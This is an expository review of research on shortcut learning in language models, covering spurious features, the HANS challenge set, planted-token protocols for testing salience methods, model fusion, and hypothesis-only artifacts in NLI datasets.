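# Which properties of shortcut features explain poor generalisation in language models

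## What shortcuts are and how their effect is measured

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns because it fits the training data, but that fails when the data change. For example, a model that classifies film reviews may rely on the director's name, and a model that answers questions about a passage may rely on where in the passage answers usually appear. These rules work well on test data that resemble the training data, so the model scores well on benchmarks but gets easy cases wrong elsewhere. Du, He and colleagues (2022) call shortcut learning a major reason why language models lack robustness in their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have found many kinds of shortcuts, and they disagree about which properties of a shortcut explain the failures.

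### Shortcut, spurious feature and target feature

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives an example of shortcuts in film reviews. Wang and Culotta fitted a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews by adding up a weight for every word in a sentence. The word "Spielberg" received a large positive weight because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. Unlike "wonderful", the name does not make a review positive, so if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may well label its negative reviews as positive. Similarly, "seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, received a larger negative weight than "failure".

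In this example, the presence of "Spielberg" is a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but does not reliably determine it. The target feature is the property that determines the label by the definition of the task, here the opinion the reviewer expresses. The shortcut is the rule "if the name occurs, answer positive". A dataset can contain a spurious feature without causing harm, since a shortcut exists only once a model bases its answers on that feature.

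The second example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In standard NLI training sets, the word "not" often appears in contradictions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) points out that a model might therefore answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Given the premise "The shop is shut on Sundays" and the hypothesis "The shop does not open on Sundays", that rule gives the wrong answer, because the premise entails the hypothesis. The target feature is the logical relation between the two sentences, and the spurious feature is the presence of "not".

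The target depends on what people want from the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bird photographs, in which the background is spurious if the task is to sort birds by their own characteristics but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat. Sometimes the training data don't determine the target. An undated forum post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes a language model trained to separate Spanish code from English prose, so that language and type of text coincided perfectly in the training set. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed that the model had learned to sort by language.

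Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues criticise the field for using its terms informally, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in use. Under the first, a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data and fails when the distribution shifts. Under the second, it is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. Under the third, it is any feature that small adversarial changes to the input can exploit.

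Li and colleagues propose a fourth, which compares two features, α and β. Take pairs of inputs that differ in α and agree in β, and compute

S(α) = E[δ(f(x), f(x′)) − δ(y, y′)],

where f(x) is the model's answer, y is the true label, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they are not. S(α) is low when the model gives different answers to inputs that share a label. S(β) is the same quantity for pairs that differ in β and agree in α. If S(α) is smaller than S(β), then α is a shortcut relative to β, and half the difference measures the bias.

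The definition is exact but very broad. Li and colleagues prove that, where a fully correct feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. Saying that a model used a shortcut then means little more than saying it made mistakes, so it can hardly explain those mistakes. They also hold that every shortcut is easy to learn. Whether ease of learning explains shortcut failures is disputed, so it seems better to leave it out of the definition and test it experimentally.

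A looser definition has been enough for experiments. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learns from its training dataset and that is "not expected to hold under a slight distribution shift".

### The models behind the older evidence

Most of the older evidence comes from two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent model, which processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends of the text. BERT, a Transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2018, processes the tokens together, using a mechanism called attention that relates each token to the others.

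The two also differ in their training. BERT is first pre-trained on a very large body of text, where it learns to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. It is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on labelled examples of one task, such as NLI pairs with their correct answers. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) describe this two-stage process as the basis of most NLP systems of the time in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. The LSTMs in these studies had no comparable pre-training of the whole network.

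Many known shortcuts come from the labelled data. Crowd workers wrote much of it quickly and cheaply, and their habits left patterns in the text. Du and colleagues report that in natural language inference (NLI) data, hypotheses that follow from the premise are shorter on average than neutral ones, which suggests that workers made them by deleting words from the premise. A model can learn the resulting word overlap without learning anything about entailment.

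Fine-tuned neural models also treat "Spielberg" much as the simple classifier did. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) shows that after RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, is fine-tuned, its internal representation of "Spielberg" lies close to those of words that express real praise.

### How to attribute a failure to a shortcut

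Ordinary test data do little to reveal shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answers on test pictures with the same layout. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had relied on location.

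An out-of-distribution test measures a shortcut's effect on data in which the correlations of the training data are absent, weakened or reversed. Reversal gives the cleanest comparison. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into texts from Go Emotions, a dataset of short texts that they reduced to four emotion labels. They added it to none of the neutral texts, a third of those labelled amusement, two thirds of those labelled joy and all of those labelled excitement. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. BERT scored 91.4% on the first and 20.3% on the second, which is worse than picking one of the four labels at random. By design, the two sets differ only in where "honestly" occurs, so little else could explain the drop.

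Researchers don't control the feature in natural data, so they have to compare groups of examples. Wang and Culotta measure accuracy separately on negative and positive sentences that contain "spielberg". A third method is to build a challenge set of test examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Accuracy can also drop because the new examples are harder or differ from the old ones in some unintended way. Bastings and colleagues control for this. They plant artificial tokens that determine the label, train one model with them and one without, and test both on examples where only the planted tokens predict the label. BERT models trained with the tokens scored at least 99.7%, while the control models scored 50%, which is chance.

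Better accuracy on out-of-distribution data is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on a shortcut. *Think Twice* (2023), a study of question answering, finds that even models trained directly on out-of-distribution datasets rely on biased features more than people do.

### HANS, a worked case

The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019. They suspected that NLI models were using three rules, or heuristics, that all lead to the answer "entailment". For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They trained four models on MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset, and tested them on HANS. BERT answered 84% of MNLI's test examples correctly. Its accuracy on HANS, where chance is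 50%, was as follows:

| Heuristic | Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
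| Constituent | A premise entails any complete unit of its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. The other three models did much the same, and their accuracies were mostly under 10% on examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

HANS is harder for people than MNLI: crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of its sentences, against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the models made mistakes in only one direction, since people were about as accurate on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%).

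A lack of grammatical ability doesn't explain much either. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although earlier work had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on all six parts of the test. Some of this gain probably came from memorising templates. When they withheld certain sentence types from the added data, BERT transferred what it had learned to some of them and failed completely on others. Still, the same architecture can do the task, and McCoy and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to the training set, MNLI, where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261.

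It is less clear which of the three rules a model had learned. Each constituent is also a subsequence, and each subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so a model that has learned only the overlap rule will fail on all three parts of HANS. One of the four models had no access to word order, so it must have used overlap. Another, built on an LSTM, had access to word order but scored almost the same. BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, which could mean that it had learned a rule about adjacent words with some exceptions, or only that the subsequence templates were harder. HANS gives good evidence that these models relied on overlap in a broad sense, but whether word order was part of the rule is disputed.

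These figures are now out of date. Du and colleagues cite a later result in which RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base on HANS by about 20% in accuracy. However, when Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested large language models on six types of shortcut in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, they found that the models still relied on them to varying degrees.

### What "representative" could mean

Shortcuts can depend on a single word, on overlap, on position or on style, and this list may not be complete. To explain the failures, Bastings and colleagues picked out two properties, dependence on context and dependence on token order, and wrote that these are "representative of the poor generalization patterns of NLP models". They granted that one could propose others. Rival accounts focus on correlations with single words, the causal role of a feature (whether it is necessary or sufficient for the label),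 more abstract properties such as style and topic, or how easily a model learns the feature.

"Representative" is ambiguous here, and the candidates may rank differently depending on which meaning is used. It could mean that shortcuts with the property are common in real data. Showing this would require counting the shortcuts in natural datasets with a search method that can find every kind. A method that scores words one at a time will mostly find single-word shortcuts, even if the data contain other kinds.

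It could also mean that shortcuts with the property cause many errors. This is a different claim, as MNLI illustrates. The lexical overlap heuristic applies to about 0.6% of the training set, yet BERT failed on nearly all the HANS examples where the heuristic misleads. Because HANS consists of cases chosen to test the heuristic, its error rates do not measure how many of a model's mistakes in ordinary use come from overlap. Measuring that would require collecting errors on natural out-of-distribution data and counting how many disappear once the spurious feature is removed or balanced across the labels.

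On a third reading, shortcuts with the property are a good stand-in for others in experiments. This mattered in practice to Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts to compare salience methods, which score each input token by its importance to a model's prediction. Evidence for this reading would have to show that the methods that do best on planted shortcuts also do best on natural ones and on other types. Zhou and colleagues call the letters, punctuation marks and words planted in earlier work unrealistically explicit and too simple. Yet in their own Go Emotions tests, the single word "honestly" hurt BERT's performance more than any of the subtler shortcuts they tried. A crude shortcut may be a good stand-in for some purposes, but it is a bad one if a method that finds "honestly" every time misses a shortcut based on formal language.

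## The case for context and token order

Bastings and colleagues came to context and order while studying which salience methods a developer can trust to find shortcuts. The methods often rank tokens differently. In one sentence from a set of film reviews, a method that uses the size of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score, while gradient-times-input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that a model has linked certain names to one label could not use these conflicting scores to check.

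Nobody knows in advance which tokens matter to a trained model, so there is usually no known answer to check token-importance scores against. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by planting shortcuts, which they wanted to resemble those that models learn from real text.

### Ratings in film reviews

One example is the rating that many reviewers add to a film review. The phrase "3 out of 10" shows that the review is negative. The token "3" alone does not, since a review may mention three sequels or three good actors, and neither do the same words scattered through the text. A model that uses only the rating has therefore learned a rule that depends on a combination of tokens and their order.

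The evidence that models do this comes mainly from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020), which describes a program that looks for a small, fluent edit that changes a classifier's answer. The program blanks out the words to which the classifier is most sensitive and has a second language model fill the gaps with text that suits another label. It repeats this with more or fewer blanks until it finds a small edit that works.

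Ross and colleagues applied the program to a RoBERTa-large classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews. One review praised the characters and the acting and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" turned the prediction from positive to negative, even though all the praise remained. To see whether this was typical, they took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and counted which words the program removed or inserted more often than their frequency would predict. The words it removed most disproportionately included "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9" when it made reviews negative, and "4/10" and "4" when it made them positive.

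These counts show that ratings matter to the classifier, but not that context does. The bare "4" may appear in them because the classifier reacts to that number wherever it occurs, or because the smallest edit to a rating such as "4 out of 10" replaces only the number. The counts also treat "7/10" as one word, and a rule about one word needs no context, although RoBERTa may split "7/10" into several tokens.

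Ross and colleagues conclude only that the classifier may ignore the text when a score is present. In a December 2022 blog post, Bastings and colleagues make the stronger claim that "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive prediction even if the rest of the review turns negative. That is a different test from Ross and colleagues' example, which changed the score but not the text.

The other study behind the example is Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the sentiment flipped, without unnecessary changes. Changing the rating was one of eight common kinds of edit. One worker replaced "3 stars out of 10" with "8 stars out of 10" and "worst" with "wildest". BERT's accuracy fell from 87.4% on the original reviews to 82.2% on the rewritten ones, but the rewritten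 set mixed all eight kinds of edit, so we can't tell from the drop how much BERT relied on ratings.

The edits show that people treat the rating as part of what makes a review positive or negative. A reviewer's own score is a fairly direct statement of opinion, so it is odd to call it spurious. The model could still go wrong by letting the score override everything else in the review.

### How the protocol plants a shortcut

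Bastings and colleagues turned these ideas into three artificial shortcuts for tasks with two labels, 0 and 1. All three use two made-up indicator tokens, written here as #0 and #1, to signal the label, and one also uses a context token, #c. The table applies each shortcut to the sentence "a charming and fun movie", whose true label is 1 (positive).

| Shortcut | Rule | Example with label 0 | Example that keeps its own label |
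|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | The indicator present decides the label | a charming and #0 fun movie | a charming and fun movie |
| Token-in-context | The indicator decides the label only if #c is also present | a #c charming and #0 fun movie | a charming and #0 fun movie |
| Ordered-pair | If both indicators are present, the one that comes first decides the label | a charming and #0 fun #1 movie | a charming and #0 fun movie |

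The indicators don't occur in the original data, so their only use to the model is in the shortcut. To make each synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues copied a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples increased the size of the dataset by 20%. For shortcuts that need two tokens, they also inserted a single indicator into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, so that the model would see indicators in ordinary examples where they have no bearing on the label.

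The researchers checked that a model had learned the shortcut by comparing it with a control model trained only on the original data. On a test set of only synthetic examples, a score near 100% shows that the model applies the rule to new texts, and a score of 50% for the control shows that nothing else in those texts reveals the label. Both models should also score about equally well on the ordinary test set, which would show that the planted shortcut has not kept the model from learning the original task.

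BERT and the LSTM passed on all three datasets: SST2, a set of short film reviews of about 20 tokens; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long; and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The LSTM's lowest score on the synthetic tests was 99.8%, about the same as BERT's. Bastings and colleagues also built synthetic test sets in which the rule always contradicted the original label, so a model that still relied on the sentiment of the text would have done worse. The results were very similar.

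Once the models had passed, the planted tokens served as the correct answer for the salience methods. The main measure is precision:

precision = average over test examples of |top_k ∩ planted_k| / k

Here k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, top_k is the set of k tokens that the method scores highest, and planted_k is the set of planted tokens. For a two-token shortcut, a method that always finds one token and misses the other scores .5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

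### How the salience methods did

Bastings and colleagues compared four families of methods. All start from the model's score f for the predicted label. The model represents each token i as a vector x_i.

- The gradient method computes ∇_i f, which measures how sharply f changes when x_i changes slightly. This is itself a vector, so it has to become a single number. Gradient-L2 takes its length.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the token's own vector, ∇_i f · x_i. The result can be positive or negative.
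- Integrated gradients start from a baseline input b that contains no information. The method averages the gradient at m points on the way from b to the real input and multiplies the average by x_i − b_i.
- LIME hides random subsets of tokens, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple linear model that estimates how much each token contributes.

Each family has several settings, and the table gives the precision of one version of each. Integrated gradients here uses the vector for unknown words as the baseline, and LIME uses 3,000 random subsets.

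| Model and method | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: order | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: order | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 1.0 | .76 | .92 | 1.0 | .35 | .81 | 1.0 | .68 | .88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.0 | .87 | .71 | 1.0 | .71 | .79 | 1.0 | .71 | .78 |
| LSTM, gradient-L2 | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.0 | .50 | .52 | .37 | .54 | .56 |
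| BERT, gradient-times-input | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| BERT, gradient-L2 | .99 | .99 | 1.0 | .99 | .87 | .96 | .99 | .99 | 1.0 |
| BERT, LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 | 1.0 | .59 | .78 |

On the LSTM, gradient-times-input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to .76 on SST2 and .35 on IMDB when the shortcut needed a context token. Testing only single-token shortcuts would have made the method look more reliable than it is, and Bastings and colleagues conclude that such tests are not enough.

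The type of shortcut can also change which method is best. For the LSTM with SST2 as the source dataset, integrated gradients score higher than gradient-times-input when the shortcut depends on context (.87 against .76) but lower when it depends on order (.71 against .92).

With BERT, by contrast, gradient-L2 reached a precision of at least .99 on seven of the nine datasets, and no other method beat it by more than .01 on any of them. Its lowest score was .87, on IMDB with the token-in-context shortcut. A developer who uses BERT can therefore choose gradient-L2 without knowing whether the suspected shortcut involves one token, context or order. The choice of gradient method matters far more. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length cuts BERT's precision on single tokens in SST2 from .99 to just over .4. Gradient-times-input, which was perfect for single tokens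 on the LSTM, drops to .29 on the same task with BERT.

Two features of the design make it harder to attribute the differences to context and order. Each figure comes from one run of one trained model, so small gaps mean little. The single-token shortcut also has one token to find while the others have two, so precision might fall because the second token is harder to find, whatever its role. Comparing the token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts avoids this second problem, but the results conflict. Gradient-times-input on the LSTM did worse with context on all three datasets, while LIME on BERT did worse with order on two of them.

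### Did the models learn to use the context token?

The token-in-context shortcut has a weakness that Bastings and colleagues do not discuss, and a small example brings it out. Suppose the original dataset has 1,000 reviews, half of them with label 0 and half with label 1. The 20% enlargement adds 200 synthetic reviews. Suppose also that 100 of the original reviews receive a lone #0, again split evenly between the labels. (Bastings and colleagues don't report how many original texts received lone tokens, so this number is only for illustration.)

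In the token-in-context design, 100 of the synthetic reviews contain #0 and the context token, and all have label 0. The other 100 contain #1 and the context token. #0 occurs in 200 reviews in total, and 100 + 50 = 150 of them have label 0, so its presence predicts label 0 with probability .75 even if one ignores the context token.

In the ordered-pair design, all 200 synthetic reviews contain both #0 and #1, and half of them have label 0. When the reviews with only one of the tokens are included, #0 occurs in 300 reviews, of which 100 + 50 = 150 have label 0. The probability of label 0 given #0 is therefore .5, which is chance level.

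Adding more lone tokens to the token-in-context design would weaken the signal but not remove it. If n original reviews contain a lone #0, the probability that a review containing #0 has the shortcut's label is (100 + n/2) / (100 + n), which is still .58 when n = 500. A shortcut meant to depend on context therefore always contains a weaker single-token shortcut.

All the checks would come out as planned even if the model had learned only this weaker shortcut, answering 0 whenever it sees #0 and 1 whenever it sees #1, and never used the context token. It would get every answer right on the synthetic test set, because every review there has the context token. It would also do well on the ordinary test set, where neither indicator occurs. The model trained on the original data would still score 50% on the synthetic set.

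Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) confirmed part of this in *Fuse to Forget*, which reused the protocol for another purpose. A BERT model they trained on the single-token shortcut scored perfectly on data built for the token-in-context shortcut.

The ordered-pair test is a stricter test of order because every synthetic review contains the same two indicators, so a model can't score near 100% without using their order. But a high score doesn't show that the model needs both tokens. A model that relies on whichever indicator comes first would also pass, even if it would make the same prediction when that indicator appears alone.

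A model can reduce its training errors by learning about the context token. If another 100 original reviews in the example contain a lone #1, a model that always follows the indicator gets 100 of the 200 lone-token reviews wrong, out of 1,200 training examples. Using the context token would avoid these errors. BERT can certainly learn a rule of this kind, so it seems likely that it did.

The salience scores support this for BERT. Gradient-L2 ranked both planted tokens at the top in nearly every token-in-context example from SST2 and Toxicity, and a token that BERT did not use would be unlikely to rank that high so often. On the LSTM, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros reached .95 on Toxicity, which also suggests that the context token mattered.

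The LSTM's results on IMDB are harder to interpret because no method scored above .73. The methods may have failed, or the LSTM may sometimes have ignored the context token. In that case, a method would be right to give the token a low score, but the protocol would count this as a mistake. The mean ranks suggest that gradient-times-input, at least, did fail. It took 212 places on average to reach both tokens in its ranking, compared with 161 in a random ranking. An ignored token should score near zero and land somewhere in the middle of the list, but one of the tokens was usually close to the bottom, so it probably had a large negative score.

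An easy, direct test would be to add a lone #0 or #1 to ordinary test reviews and count how many predictions change. If the model has learned the intended rule, very few should change.

### From "can learn" to "representative"

The synthetic tests show that both models can learn a shortcut based on token order, and the salience scores make it likely that BERT, at least, can learn one based on context. Bastings and colleagues also say they believe, based on earlier work, that context and order are representative of both what current NLP models learn and how these models fail to generalise. Their experiments can't support this, because they examine only shortcuts they planted.

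Little of that earlier work is about context or order. Bastings and colleagues cite models that predict contradiction from negation words, which are single tokens. They also cite NLI models that do well without reading the premise, but that result doesn't show which features of the hypothesis the models use. Finally, they cite the three heuristics behind HANS, but researchers dispute whether the models that failed on HANS used order at all. The film ratings remain the clearest case for context.

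Even the ratings differ from the shortcuts that are supposed to represent them. "3 out of 10" works as a rating because the words are next to each other. In the planted shortcuts, the tokens can be anywhere in the text, so an ordered pair counts even if 200 words separate the two tokens. A rule that treated ratings this way would detect one in a review that mentions three friends at the start and ten minutes of credits at the end. Bastings and colleagues mention distance between tokens and exact counts as properties that other shortcuts might have, but they tested neither, although their own rating example seems to depend on distance as much as on order.

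The planted rules are also unusually reliable. When #0 and the context token occur together, the label is always 0. Ratings, names and negation words predict labels less reliably, and a model has to weigh them against the rest of the text. The experiments therefore show that models learn rules based on context and token order when those rules are perfectly reliable, but not how often models would learn such a rule instead of a simpler one that works almost as well.

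Bastings and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that too little is known about what models learn from standard datasets to identify the most prominent shortcuts. They tested only English texts, tasks with two labels, and two types of model, and they warn that other shortcuts might give different results. In their blog post, they also make a weaker claim, which their experiments support much better, that the shortcuts are representative of what a deep neural network "can learn from text data".

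The post advises developers to repeat the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or overlap, which limits how far the planted shortcuts can stand in for others. The results support this advice. If success on single tokens doesn't predict success on pairs, success on pairs may not predict success on overlap between two sentences.

There is still a good case for using planted shortcuts as a minimum test of salience methods. A method that can't find two planted tokens in a 20-word sentence is unlikely to find a subtler combination, so failure counts against it even if passing isn't informative. This argument holds even if such shortcuts are rare in real datasets.

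### The same shortcuts in *Fuse to Forget*

Zaman and colleagues used the planted shortcuts to study model fusion, in which researchers average the weights of several trained models to make a new one. They wanted to know what the new model keeps and what it loses. They could plant a different shortcut in each original model, then check whether the fused model still had it.

They fine-tuned BERT on SST2 with the three original designs and four new ones. In the "more than" shortcut, a text contains up to five indicators, and the more frequent one decides the label. In the "last token" shortcut, the last of two indicators decides the label. The OR shortcut makes the label 0 only if both indicators are #0, and the AND shortcut makes it 1 only if both are #1.

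The "more than" rule adds a new property, frequency. The "last token" rule adds less, because when a text contains one #0 and one #1, it is the ordered-pair rule with the labels swapped. Some of the designs also overlap. Zaman and colleagues point out that every token-in-context example fits the single-token rule, and every single-token example fits the "more than" rule.

Zaman and colleagues averaged six models, each trained with a different shortcut. The fused model fell to about chance on the shortcuts but did slightly better than the separate models on ordinary reviews. The drop on the shortcuts was much the same whether they relied on order, frequency or a logical combination. Whether the models had a shortcut in common mattered more. Zaman and colleagues also trained two models on the token-in-context shortcut and gave each a second shortcut that the other lacked. As they moved from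 one model's weights to the other's, accuracy on the common shortcut dropped only a little, while the other two shortcuts disappeared.

Mixing two models gives another hint that BERT learns to use the context token. A model trained on the single-token shortcut and one trained on the token-in-context shortcut both score perfectly on token-in-context data, but mixtures of the two are less accurate. The models therefore probably learned different rules, since mixtures should have kept a single-token rule that both had learned. This evidence is indirect because the models could also have stored the same rule in different ways.

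Zaman and colleagues then moved from planted shortcuts to social biases, which gave them a chance to see whether the findings carried over. They used tweets labelled with the age and gender of their authors. In one training set, men had written 80% of the tweets with a positive label and 20% of those with a negative one. In the other, the same was true of young authors. They measured bias as the gap between the model's predictions for the two groups, where 0 means no gap:

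| Model | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | .185 | .122 |
| Fused from both biased models | .063 | .047 |
| Trained on both sets combined | .099 | .033 |

Fusion reduced both gaps, as the results with planted shortcuts had suggested. A model trained on all the data together had kept most of the planted shortcuts, but here combined training reduced the age gap nearly as much as fusion did, and the gender gap more.

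Zaman and colleagues explain the difference by how merging the datasets changes the correlations. Each set was balanced for the other attribute, so if the two are the same size, the share of positive tweets written by men falls from 80% to 65%. A planted rule doesn't weaken this way, because it has no exceptions however much data one adds. For this question, the planted shortcuts were a poor stand-in for these correlations because they were too reliable, and context and order mattered little.

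## The case for single words, and the dispute over which correlations are spurious

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts that depend on pairs of tokens, but many of the shortcuts researchers had already found in real datasets involve single words. Other researchers instead see these single-word correlations as the central problem. They argue that because a word's meaning depends on its context, no word should predict the label on its own, and that models trained on a dataset in which one does will learn the wrong thing. Critics reply that this standard classifies too many correlations as spurious, including some that a model needs.

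### Labels without the premise

In 2018, two groups of researchers showed that a classifier can often label an NLI example correctly without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a bidirectional LSTM. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so one might expect such a classifier to do no better than always picking the most common label. Both did far better on MNLI and on SNLI, an older dataset of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions:

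| Dataset | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | LSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues, which they call annotation artifacts, to the way crowd workers wrote the data. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers seem to have found quick tricks for each. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". They often made a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose or a reason, and a contradiction by adding a negation or saying that the people described were asleep. The instructions may have encouraged these tricks. The sample premise was "Two dogs are running through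 a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

Some words nearly give the answer away. Poliak and colleagues computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of a word's occurrences that come with label l. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. The share of contradictions was 88% for "sleeping" and 84% for "cat".

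However, single words can't explain all of the classifiers' accuracy. The most predictive words are rare. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Poliak and colleagues tested ten NLI datasets, and on six their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six, FN+, has few frequent words that strongly predict a label. Its creators made hypotheses by swapping a word in the premise for a supposed paraphrase, which often produced ungrammatical sentences. When Poliak and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. The classifier may therefore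 have used grammaticality, which depends on how words combine.

On SPR, another of the datasets, the classifier did well by using general knowledge about the world. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can guess which is true without a premise. The classifier scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for always guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best published model, which, unlike the classifier, could read the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge isn't strictly wrong, although it makes the dataset a poor test of inference.

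Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that can read the premise use these clues. They split the test sets into easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had not. They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time. The most accurate, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that DIIN relied on the same clues, but its accuracy on the hard examples was still about twice chance level, so it must have used the premise as well. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as containing more unusual inferences.

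Researchers still train hypothesis-only classifiers to look for artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one based on ELECTRA, a pre-trained Transformer.

### Competency problems

The NLI results left open which correlations count as artifacts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. It defines a competency problem as a task in which p(y | x_i), the probability of label y given feature x_i, is the same for every label, which makes it 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three.

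This applies even to "amazing" in film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is more common in positive reviews and that a program built only to sort reviews should use this. But "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. If a dataset lets a model score well from the word alone, the score doesn't show that the model understands how words combine. Their claim is therefore more about what a dataset can test than about which models will fail on new data.

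Real datasets rarely meet this standard, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of human bias to explain why. Suppose that a person draws examples from an unbiased pool, in which half of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive. Whenever the person draws a negative review with "amazing" in it, they throw it back with probability r. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

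(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds. Collecting more reviews the same way doesn't bring the share back to a half, and it makes the bias easier to detect.

To find such biases, they use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share expected without bias. For example, if a word occurs in 400 NLI hypotheses and half of them are contradictions, p̂ is 1/2. With three labels, p0 is 1/3, so the numerator is 1/2 − 1/3 ≈ 0.167. The denominator is √((1/3)(2/3)/400) ≈ 0.0236, which gives z ≈ 7.1. Gardner and colleagues set the significance level at 0.01 and divided it by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary to limit false alarms from testing so many words. This puts the cut-off at a z of about 5, so the word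 counts as an artifact.

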